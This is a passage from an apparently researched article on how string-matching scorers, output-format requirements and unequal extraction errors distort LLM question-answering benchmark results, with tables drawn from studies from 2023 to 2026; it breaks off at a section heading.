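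A response of several sentences can also include the gold answer in a statement that makes no sense. Stolfo had older open models write long answers from retrieved passages, then used another model to check each sentence against those passages and related pre-training documents. When Pythia 12B answered ambiguous factual questions, nearly half of the sentences in responses containing at least one gold answer had no support in either source. Many of these unsupported sentences put correct names into false or nonsensical statements. But the search covered only a few training documents per sentence, so some unsupported sentences may be true, and the share of undeserved credit is probably well below half.

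### Comparisons with human graders in 2023

The two main studies of these errors are from 2023, and the models they tested are long out of date. The studies remain useful because people graded thousands of free-text answers in both.

Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from 12 systems to 301 random questions from NQ-Open. Ten were older systems that search for passages and produce a short answer. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT with different prompts, one containing only the question and the other also containing 64 solved examples from the benchmark's training data. Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled their 202 disagreements.

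| System | Exact match | F1 | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², the best system by exact match | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |
| DPR, an older search-based system | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |

The examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21.3 points but its human-graded score by only 4.4, a gain that could be chance with 301 questions. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the scoring, presumably because the examples taught the model to answer in the short style of the gold answers. F1 had the same problem, showing a gain of 23 points. InstructGPT with examples ranked second-last by exact match but first by human grading.

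Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a gold answer in different words. This group included the 10.1% of all 493 that appeared inside a longer explanation, like the one about Michael Jordan, and that containment would have accepted. Another 20.6% answered questions whose gold lists were incomplete. For example, the list for "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" left out the United States Postal Service. Another 15.0% were more or less specific than the gold answer, as with "July 4, 1960" and "1960". Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers, which a better matching test can't fix.

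The other study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), was larger and tested containment. Five systems answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Four were language models or chatbots, which received only the question. The fifth, FiD, was an older system that reads retrieved passages and writes short answers. Wang and colleagues scored FiD by exact match and the other four by one-way containment, because they considered exact match unsuitable for long answers.

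On the Natural Questions set, the string tests and the human graders disagreed on about 16% of responses. The string tests marked 14.7% of all responses wrong that the graders had judged correct, and marked 1.1% correct that the graders had judged wrong. One rejected response gave a video game's release date as "September 8, 2010", when the gold answer was "8 September 2010".

The errors were large enough to reverse one comparison. ChatGPT-3.5 beat FiD by 4.1 points according to the human graders (73.0% to 68.9%), but trailed it by 1.3 points according to the string tests (57.9% to 59.2%). Using different rules for the two models didn't cause the reversal. FiD was scored by exact match, and any response that passes exact match also passes containment, so scoring FiD by containment could not have reduced its lead. The string tests missed 24% of ChatGPT-3.5's correct answers and 15% of FiD's,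 even though ChatGPT-3.5 had the more lenient test.

On TriviaQA the string tests scored all five systems 7 to 8 points too low, but they ranked the systems in the same order as the human graders because the error was about equal for each. TriviaQA's long lists of aliases may partly explain this, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Newer evidence

Exact match still causes the same problem in papers from 2026. Kamthan tested models on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. The small open model Llama-3.2-3B scored 45.0% by exact match, and Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku scored 33.0%. Their F1 scores were 58.3% and 50.7%, which narrows the gap from 12 points to 7.6. Kamthan warns against concluding that Llama is the better model, because Claude tends to add a few words. Three examples that failed exact match were "Wichita, Kansas", "the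 French language" for "French", and "in the year 1912" for "1912". The explanation is plausible, but three examples aren't enough to tell how much of the gap it accounts for, and Kamthan didn't regrade the full set.

The two measures also give conflicting results for Kamthan's own method, which retrieves more passages when the model seems unsure. It raised Claude's exact-match score on these questions by half a point and lowered its F1 by 0.8. Both changes are far too small to mean anything with 200 questions, but if a paper reported only one measure, that choice would determine whether the method appeared to help or hurt.

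Containment scoring can also favour methods that retrieve passages. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to memorise a set of documents and tested it on 4,000 questions about them, with and without retrieved passages in the prompt. They graded the responses with both a language model and one-way containment.

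| | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as grader | 88.4% | 90.0% | 1.6 points |
| One-way containment | 69.1% | 78.1% | 9.0 points |

Kujanpää and colleagues explain that a model given the passage can copy its wording, while a model answering from memory may put the same fact differently. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the design of the benchmark, because the gold answers are excerpts from the documents and a copied phrase is therefore likely to match. The language model's grades were wrong in about 2% of 1,000 cases checked by hand, and the error rate was similar for all the models, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

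Tran's October 2026 study shows what happens when the prompt contains the gold answer. It tests whether models correct a mistake when a user replies to them. Tran preregistered the scoring rule, a two-way containment test on whole words, before generating any answers for the main replications. The second replication also used an LLM judge, but the judge fell short of the accuracy threshold Tran had set in advance. Containment therefore remained the main scorer, and Tran reported the other labels alongside it.

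Containment greatly overstated how often Mistral-7B corrected its answers. In one test, Tran took 139 questions that the model had answered incorrectly twice and gave it the correct answer in what looked like a retrieved note. Mistral then corrected itself 71% of the time according to containment, but only 25% according to a language model that read the full responses. Mistral tended to repeat the suggested answer in a longer sentence, sometimes only to reject it, as in the example with Norman Rockwell and Edward Hopper. The gap was smaller when the user stated the answer plainly, with 72% by containment and 55% by the language model. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B mostly replied with the bare answer, which leaves less room for this error.

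Wang and colleagues found few responses wrongly marked correct, partly because their chatbots received only the question. When a model's response contains the gold answer, that is probably the answer the model is giving if the prompt didn't mention it, but this is much less certain if the prompt did.

Tran's preregistered conclusions held under containment, but one of them depends on the labels. Tran predicted that messages without an answer in them would repair fewer than 15% of a model's persistent errors. For one such message to Llama-3-8B, containment counted 15 repairs out of 160 (9.4%). Labels from the judge, with a further reading of the disputed cases, gave 24 out of 160, or exactly 15%, which would refute the prediction. However, 9 of those 24 were never errors under the new labels. Excluding all 11 questions that were never errors leaves 15 repairs out of 149 (10.1%), so the original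 conclusion is probably right.

### Why researchers still match strings

String matching needs almost no compute because no model has to read the responses. It always gives the same response the same mark, while a language model used as a judge may not, and anyone can look up why a response failed. A researcher who finds a fault can fix the rule and rescore the saved responses in seconds. In 2023, string matching was sometimes also more accurate than a model judge. Containment agreed with human graders on 82.3% of Bing Chat's answers to the Natural Questions set, compared with 69.5% for GPT-3.5 as a judge. Judges have improved since, but Tran's experience suggests that researchers should still check a judge before relying on it.

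Better gold answers also remove many errors. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, an older benchmark whose gold answers are regular expressions that allow varied wording. The scores were still about 10 points too low on average, but the patterns ranked the seven systems in the same order as the human graders, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

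Kamalloo and colleagues expanded the gold list for NQ-Open with every answer that the graders had accepted. Since the additions came from all 12 systems, they gave none of the 12 an advantage over the others. A system tested later could still lose marks for a correct answer that none of the 12 had given.

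## Whether asking for a format changes the answer itself

A prompt that asks for a particular format may lead the model to write fewer correct answers, and a better extractor can't recover a correct answer that the model didn't write. A benchmark score doesn't show whether the model answered incorrectly or the extractor missed a correct answer.

### Two losses with the same score

Suppose a model scores 78% on 100 questions when it answers freely, and 60% when it has to answer in JSON, a text format that puts each piece of data in a named field. In free text, it got 80 questions right, but the extractor missed two of those answers. In JSON, it may have got 80 right again, with the extractor missing 20, or it may have got only 62 right, with the extractor missing two. A better extractor would close the gap only if the model got 80 right in both formats.

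In general, a score is

S = T − m + c

where T is the percentage of responses that a careful reader would mark correct, m is the percentage falsely rejected, and c is the percentage falsely credited. The difference in score between two formats equals the difference in T only if m − c is the same for both.

Extractors miss formatted answers for the reasons described earlier, such as a missing bracket or a unit in the answer field. A format could also make the answer itself worse in several ways. Models write from left to right, so if the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model must answer before working anything out. A form with many fields uses up tokens, which can push a response over the length limit. A format may also lead the model to show less of its working. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, paired about 110,000 structured responses with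 free-text responses to the same questions, and 71% of the structured ones were shorter. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

To separate the two losses, researchers need either an extractor that finds the intended answer in every response or a human or machine reader that ignores the format.

Lee and colleagues compared free text with JSON and three other formats on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Partway through the study, they switched from a rule-based scorer to an LLM judge that compared each response with the gold answer. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average with the rule-based scorer, but by 6.6 points with the judge. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the scoring rules. For example, the rule-based scorer marked "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong because the gold answer was "3,5,7".

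### *Let Me Speak Freely?* and its critics

The claim that format requests harm reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The study compared four conditions, from the loosest to the strictest:

- the model answers in natural language;
- the model answers in natural language, and a second prompt has it convert the response to a format;
- the prompt asks for JSON or one of two similar formats, XML and YAML, with a reasoning field and an answer field;
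- the provider's "JSON mode", a setting meant to ensure valid JSON, is switched on.

Tam and colleagues tested five models with nine wordings of each prompt. On three reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually scored lowest and natural language highest. On classification tasks, where the answer comes from a fixed list, requiring a structured format often raised scores. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% on a medical diagnosis test in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode.

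When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text but only 1.8% in JSON mode, one of the worst results. The score fell because the model put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response.

Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers so that format errors wouldn't distort the comparison. They also scored GSM8K responses with a regular expression that looked for "The final answer is" followed by a number. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% with the regular expression and 75.5% with Claude's extraction, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 25.8% and 69.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 49.3% in JSON, so researchers who relied on the regular expression might have concluded that JSON helps.

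The structured responses could still fail to parse, however, and the error rates varied widely. These are the GSM8K results for JSON requested in the prompt:

| Model | Free text | JSON | JSON responses with parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

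Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses. This is right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, but probably wrong for Claude 3 Haiku, which lost 63. If Haiku's unparseable responses were correct as often as its free-text ones, and each was counted as wrong, they would account for about 52 of those points. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Haiku scored 87.0%.

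The best-known reply is Will Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, which .txt published in November 2024. The company works on structured generation, which makes a model's output follow a set format, so it has a commercial interest in showing that formats do no harm. Kurt used Outlines, a program for enforcing formats, for the reruns. Rémi Louf, the company's chief executive, co-maintains Outlines and presented it in *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation* (Louf, 2024).

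Kurt's strongest objection is that the prompts weren't equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told Llama-3-8B "You must use the tool", but named no tool, didn't mention JSON and didn't list the fields. Kurt also questioned treating Claude as a perfect reader of the responses. On one set of recorded Llama responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a few looser patterns. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at the responses the strict one had missed, so the comparison favoured them.

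With better prompts, Kurt found no loss from structured generation on any of the three reasoning tasks:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small, and the four points on last letters amount to six questions out of 150. The 73% on that task comes from a prompt that already asked for JSON, so the comparison shows that enforcing JSON did no harm but does not test the effect of asking for it. In the other reruns, the free-text prompt scored 66% on the same task, which suggests that asking for JSON did no harm either, but that prompt differed in other ways.

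Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, addressed unequal prompts by converting one template into each format. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks and found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance levels. Several tasks were also too easy to show much difference between formats. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o scored about 95% in every format. On a harder test about computer operations, the score rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study is good evidence against a large general loss for GPT-4o, but it can't rule out losses on tasks that are difficult for the model.

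### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it, which is called constrained decoding. Studies differ on whether this lowers scores more than asking for the format does. Verma measured the two effects separately on 200 GSM8K questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when asked for JSON, and 55.2% when software enforced it. Qwen3-8B scored 90.9%, 95.1% and 93.9% under the same three conditions. Across six open models tested by Lee and colleagues, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

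Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. If y is the correct answer and the format allows it, then

P_enforced(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. No Z is greater than 1, so the division never lowers the probability of the correct answer. The proof assumes the same prompt and the same reasoning before the answer. A JSON grammar that also covers the reasoning field can change the reasoning, which is probably how Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points. Nguyen and colleagues also count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so part of the benefit they measure comes from easier reading.

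A length limit can easily be mistaken for an effect of format. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because Verma had left its long reasoning mode on, and most responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

### *Capacity, Not Format*

Prompts that ask for a format are usually longer than other prompts, and the extra instructions could themselves make answers worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controlled for this with a "detailed prose" prompt, which asks for the same content as the JSON prompt (what the problem is, the known values, the approach, and each step with a check) but lets the model write ordinary text. The JSON prompt has 1,774 characters, the prose prompt 1,280, and the plain step-by-step prompt 82.

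The main test used 100 of the hardest MATH problems, a set Fan calls MATH-Hard. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet's score barely fell. Haiku's fell 36.2 points, 8 with the longer instructions and another 28.2 with the format. XML had similar effects. On the easier GSM8K questions, no format made a statistically significant difference for any model.

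Most of Haiku's 36-point loss with JSON came from truncation, although Fan reports no parsing failures and attributes all the losses to reasoning. The extractor falls back on the last number in the response, which it can usually find even when the response is cut off mid-calculation. Haiku reached the 2,048-token limit on 49% of its JSON responses, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its step-by-step score.

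The GPT-4o-mini results are better evidence that a format can harm reasoning. None of the model's responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Fan also classified, by type of error, 81 cases in which a model solved a problem step by step but failed with JSON. The most common errors were missing reasoning, arithmetic mistakes and a wrong approach, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain much of the loss.

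In another experiment, Fan varied the set of fields that the JSON had to contain, called the schema:

| Model | No format | Answer only | One reasoning field | Separate steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

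A schema with one reasoning field and an answer field did not clearly harm any model. GPT-4o fell to 17% when the schema had no room for reasoning. For the other two weaker models, the full schema was the most harmful. It is longer, more nested and more repetitive than the other schemas, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The results in the table may also explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5, since their schemas had only a reasoning field and an answer field.

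Fan proposes that producing the format competes with reasoning, and that a model performs worse when it has little capacity to spare. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON, so accuracy alone doesn't measure spare capacity. But on the problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Sonnet may be less resistant to format effects than the tables suggest. When Fan later reran it with the full schema, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, because Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same. But a server problem that affected only the full schema would produce the same pattern of scores as a format that made Sonnet's answers worse.

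Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 96.2% with step-by-step prompting and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.092). Adding 198 graduate-level science questions gave p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results, and including a third benchmark raised p to 0.17. These results are a reason to test strong models on hard problems, but they aren't firm evidence that JSON lowers accuracy.

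A format request can even improve newer models' answers. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an explicit JSON requirement improved the decisions themselves, raising GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs of decision tasks from 76.7% to 98.3%. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. The gains may have come from a more explicit prompt making the task clearer, rather than from JSON itself.

### Easy extraction or free reasoning

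For multiple-choice questions, Molfese and colleagues tested each of four prompts with several methods of extracting the answer from the response. The first prompt contained only the question and options, the second asked for reasoning, the third required a format such as "Answer: C", and the fourth showed five solved examples. The extraction methods were a set of 18 regular expressions, a comparison of the probabilities of the option letters, and two versions of xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with human readers, on the chance-corrected scale described earlier.

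| Reader | Question only | Reasoning | Required format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, larger version | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Every automatic method of reading answers did best when the prompt required a format. When the model reasoned first, agreement fell by 13.6 points for regular expressions but only 1.7 points for people.

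The same format requirement lowered accuracy. When xFinder extracted the answers, the eight models scored 1.7 points higher on average with the question-only prompt than with the prompt that required the format. The gap was 2.5 points in science and mathematics, but there was little difference in the humanities. A prompt that requires "Answer: C" leaves little room to write out reasoning, which probably matters more for a calculation than for recalling a fact.

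Molfese and colleagues suggest that free responses may be even better than measured, because xFinder still misreads some of them. But its errors can also make free responses look better than they are. When the researchers altered 1,000 responses so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning, the larger xFinder recognised only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and could write only 512 tokens, so the size of the trade-off may be different for current models.

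### One format for every method

Requiring the same format from every prompting method makes answers easier to extract and extraction errors more equal across methods. But it can reduce T, the true accuracy, more for some methods than for others. A step-by-step method may have to fit its reasoning into fields, which can disrupt it, while a method that asks for a bare answer has no reasoning to disrupt.

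In Fan's results, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% on MATH-Hard with plain step-by-step reasoning, 37.4% when it had to reason inside the full JSON schema, and 56.7% when the prompt told it to reason freely first and then write the JSON. A researcher who required JSON from both methods would find that reasoning first scored 19 points higher, mostly because of the format requirement.

The safest shared format is probably a short one that comes after the reasoning, such as a marked final line. Another option is to let the model answer freely and convert the response in a second call. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy over single-call formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. However, the second call costs more, and the conversion can introduce errors.

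Neither option guarantees that the format will affect every method equally. *Lost in Formatting* (2026), a study of extracting information from text, found that changing only the output format could shift F1 by more than 40%, and that no format was best for every model and dataset. Researchers who require a shared format therefore need to test each method with and without it, on the same models and questions they will use in the comparison.

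## How one scoring rule can favour one prompting method

Scoring two prompting methods with the same program is fair only if the program makes mistakes at about the same rates on both sets of responses. When the rates differ, the worse method can get the higher score.

### The arithmetic of unequal errors

Let a be a method's true accuracy, meaning the share of its responses that a careful reader would mark correct. Let s be the share of its correct answers that the scoring rule credits, and f the share of its wrong answers that the rule credits. The measured score is then

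M = a·s + (1 − a)·f

A perfect rule has s = 1 and f = 0, so M equals a. The formula agrees with S = T − m + c, used earlier to compare formats, but it expresses false rejections and false credit as rates.

Suppose that methods A and B have the same s and the same f. Subtracting one score from the other gives

M_A − M_B = (a_A − a_B)·(s − f)

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The order stays the same whenever s is greater than f, meaning the rule credits correct answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers need roughly 1.4 times as many questions to detect the smaller gap, but they can trust the ranking. The TriviaQA scores from Wang and colleagues, described earlier, fit this pattern.

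If the rates differ between the methods, the difference in scores becomes

M_A − M_B = (a_A − a_B)·(s̄ − f̄) + ā·(s_A − s_B) + (1 − ā)·(f_A − f_B)

where a bar marks the average of the two methods. Only the part containing a_A − a_B depends on which method is more accurate. The rest comes from the scoring rule, and it can be large enough to reverse the order. Here is an example with 1,000 questions for each method:

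| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (a) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers credited (s) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Share of wrong answers credited (f) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Correct answers credited | 560 of 700 | 608 of 620 |
| Wrong answers credited | 0 of 300 | 19 of 380 |
| Measured score | 56.0% | 62.7% |

Method A scores 6.7 points lower than method B, although it is 8 points better. Its real advantage adds 6.9 points to the difference, but the missed correct answers subtract 11.9 and the false credit for B another 1.7.

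These rates are not extreme, since the strict GSM8K filter failed on about a fifth of Llama-3-8B's responses. Method A might produce long reasoning and often omit the delimiter, while B produces short answers that include it.

The closer two methods are in true accuracy, the smaller the difference in s needed to reverse their ranking. If the rule never credits wrong answers, the less accurate method, B, scores higher whenever s_A/s_B is less than a_B/a_A. For true accuracies of 70% and 62%, that limit is 0.89. For 70% and 68%, it is 0.97, so s_A only has to be about 3% lower than s_B. Many published gains from prompting methods are about the size of this two-point gap.

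A larger benchmark makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If each method answers its own random sample of 100 questions, the 6.7-point gap in the example is about one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The gap is three standard errors with 1,000 questions per method and nearly ten with 10,000, so a significance test would strongly support that ranking.

A researcher who knew both rates could recover the true accuracy as a = (M − f)/(s − f). Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for an imperfect medical test. But the researcher has to measure s and f separately for each method, which means having people read a sample of its responses.

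### Dividing by format compliance

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, proposed a correction that needs no human readers. Their scorer gives zero to every response that breaks the required format. They then divide the score by the format compliance:

estimated accuracy = measured score / format compliance

If a method scores 0.45 and 75% of its responses comply, the estimate is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. This is simply the accuracy among the responses that the scorer could read. It equals the method's overall accuracy only if the unread responses are right just as often, and the true value can be quite different if they aren't:

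| Share of unread responses that are right | True accuracy | Error of the 0.60 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.15 too high |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 too high |
| 60% | 0.60 | none |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.10 too low |

In general, the error is (1 − q)·(p_read − p_unread), where q is the compliance, and p_read and p_unread are the accuracies of the read and unread responses. A method with many unread responses therefore gains most from the correction if those responses are mostly wrong.

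Do and colleagues also give a test of whether an estimate is reliable. It requires

q ≥ 1 / (1 + n·(ε/(v·σ))²)

where n is the number of questions, ε is the acceptable error, σ is the standard deviation of the marks on compliant responses, and v is about 2 for 95% confidence. They set ε at 5 points and used 200 questions for most benchmarks. With 60% accuracy among the readable responses, the required compliance is then about 65%. The example above has 75% and would pass, even if the estimate were 10 points too high. The test treats the readable responses as a random sample of all responses, so it can detect that there are too few of them but not that they answer easier questions.

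By this test, 78.3% of the estimates in the study were reliable. The study covered 15 formats and four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. One result suggests that the correction leaves some format errors in place. Mistral-7B had an estimated accuracy of 58.7% on multiple-choice questions when it had to give the letter of an option, but 4.2% when it had to give the option's text. Blind guessing would do much better than 4.2%, so that estimate is probably far too low. This may be partly because the formula returns zero if no response complies with the required format.

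The correction addresses a real problem. Do and colleagues note that a default value for unread responses may not match what the model answered, and that a chain of extractors for 15 formats would be complex and unreliable. Their assumption is reasonable when responses fail only because of a missing bracket or marker, which may have little to do with the question's difficulty, but it is unreasonable for truncated responses, which were nearly all wrong when Fan tested Claude Haiku 4.5.

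### Leaving out unreadable responses

Some researchers make the same correction, without calling it one, by excluding unreadable responses from the score. *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025) does this when testing a system that writes prompts automatically. The system matches the user's description of a task to the closest group of known tasks, then combines three or four techniques that suit that group, such as asking the model to act as an expert, adding emotional pressure and asking for a plan.

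They tested the new method with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and ran each task ten times. The comparison included the benchmark's original prompts and prompts from a generator made by Anthropic. In another version of the method, they tuned the temperature (which controls how random the output is) for each task.

All the prompts gave the same instruction to end with "The answer is:" and the answer. The new method's sample prompt even warned that the automated evaluation would fail if the model ignored the format. Its responses still broke the format more often than those of the other methods:

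| | Original prompts | Anthropic's generator | New method | New method, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable responses, average of 23 tasks | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Average score, unreadable counted as wrong | 23.6 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| Average score, unreadable excluded | 23.9 | 24.7 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Zebra Puzzles, unreadable responses | 1.0% | 1.6% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
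| Zebra Puzzles, unreadable counted as wrong | 37.4 | 42.0 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Zebra Puzzles, unreadable excluded | 37.8 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 45.7 |

The new method beats the original prompts by 3.0 points when unreadable responses count as wrong and by 4.1 when they are left out. Much of the lead comes from one task, Object Counting, where the score rose from 10.8 to 70.0 and almost every response was readable. On the other 22 tasks, the average lead is 0.4 points when unreadable responses count as wrong and 1.5 when they are left out.

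Tuning the temperature raises the average score by half a point with the exclusions and lowers it by 0.2 points without them. It raises the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the hardest tasks, in both cases.

On Zebra Puzzles, a set of logic puzzles, the tuned method moves from last place to first. To be truly ahead of Anthropic's generator there, it would need about 39% of its unreadable responses to be right, compared with about 45% of the readable ones. That is possible if the model mostly wrote something like "ANSWER: (A)" instead of the required phrase, but very unlikely if most of the responses reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer. Ikenoue and colleagues mention both faults but don't report how common each was. Truncation is a plausible cause because the new prompts ask the model to analyse the difficulties, make a plan and write out its execution in full.

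Temperature tuning may have added to the problem. Ikenoue and colleagues chose the temperature with the highest average score on 40 questions per task. If they also excluded unreadable responses at that stage, a temperature could have scored highest because the model failed to finish the harder puzzles, which were then left out of the average.

Ikenoue and colleagues argue that leaving out non-compliant responses gives a cleaner measure of how well a prompt elicits correct answers. This holds for a misplaced label but not for a truncated response, because a prompt that makes the model run out of space before answering has failed to elicit an answer. They report both sets of scores and the rate of non-compliance for every task, so readers can check the effect.

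### An effect that changes sign with the parser

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) provides the clearest case of a scoring rule determining the result of a prompt comparison. The study concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of three-part facts such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". A program selects facts relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. Canedo wanted to know whether telling the model to use only those facts harms accuracy.

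Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each answered the same 125 questions with two prompts. The strict prompt told the model to use only the provided facts and to write "Answer:" followed by a short answer and then the facts it had used as evidence. The permissive prompt let the model combine the facts with its own knowledge and didn't specify a format. For the main comparison, both prompts contained the correct facts.

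The parser looked for a line beginning with "Answer:". If it found none, a fallback read the response as free text. The scorer then calculated token-level F1 (from 0 to 1) against the gold answers.

The fallback recovered answers from 76 responses, all to the permissive prompt. It raised that prompt's average score by 0.085 and left the strict prompt's unchanged. Canedo calculated the difference in score between the two prompts with and without the fallback. A positive difference means that the strict prompt scored worse.

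| Questions | Cost with the fallback | Cost without the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.045 (p = 0.005) | −0.039 (p = 0.041) |
| Model knew nothing without the facts | −0.012 (p = 0.521) | −0.090 (p < 0.001) |
| Model knew a little | +0.042 (p = 0.126) | −0.034 (p = 0.298) |
| Model knew the answer | +0.127 (p = 0.006) | +0.024 (p = 0.632) |

A researcher who scores the responses with the fallback would conclude that the restriction significantly lowers accuracy, but scoring the same responses without the fallback shows that the restriction significantly raises it.

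The fallback also changes the apparent explanation for the effect. With the fallback, the restriction seems to hurt only on questions the model could already answer, which makes sense because the strict prompt tells it not to use that knowledge. Without the fallback, the harm on those questions is indistinguishable from zero, and the restriction seems to help most when the model has no relevant knowledge. Either pattern would be easy to explain in a paper. Canedo reports that four results in earlier drafts depended on this comparison.

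The two estimates come from the same stored responses, so chance does not explain the difference between them, and adding questions could not resolve it. Switching the fallback on changes s, and perhaps f, for the permissive prompt but changes neither for the strict one. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals around two different values, one on each side of zero, making both results more significant.

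The estimate with the fallback is probably closer to the truth, since the permissive prompt didn't include an instruction to write an "Answer:" line and a response shouldn't lose marks for lacking one. Its size still can't be trusted, because F1 penalises extra words and may score a correct free-text answer too low. Canedo had not validated the parser on either format and declines to give a figure for the effect.

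The problem would not have been visible in average scores. Across all 16 experiments and 30,841 trials in the study, the fallback changed the average score by only 0.003. Comparisons in which both conditions used the strict prompt were unaffected. For example, replacing the irrelevant facts in the prompt with facts about something unrelated changed F1 by 0.003, with or without the fallback.

The strict prompt both restricts the model to the provided facts and imposes a format, so even a perfect scorer would not isolate the effect of the restriction. In another of Canedo's experiments, F1 fell by 0.021 when the evidence had to come before the answer, which suggests that format matters by itself. Canedo therefore proposes validating the scorer on both formats, using the same output format for both prompts, and testing the restriction separately.

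Another scoring fault in the study affected 144 trials, all in one condition. Canedo wrote the facts in seven notations and measured how often models cited facts that were really in the prompt. One notation, Cypher, uses short variable names for people and places, and the models copied those names into their citations. The evaluator gave credit only for full names, so Cypher scored 0.686, the lowest of the seven. After Canedo fixed the evaluator, Cypher scored 0.839.

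### Network-of-Thought and chain-of-thought

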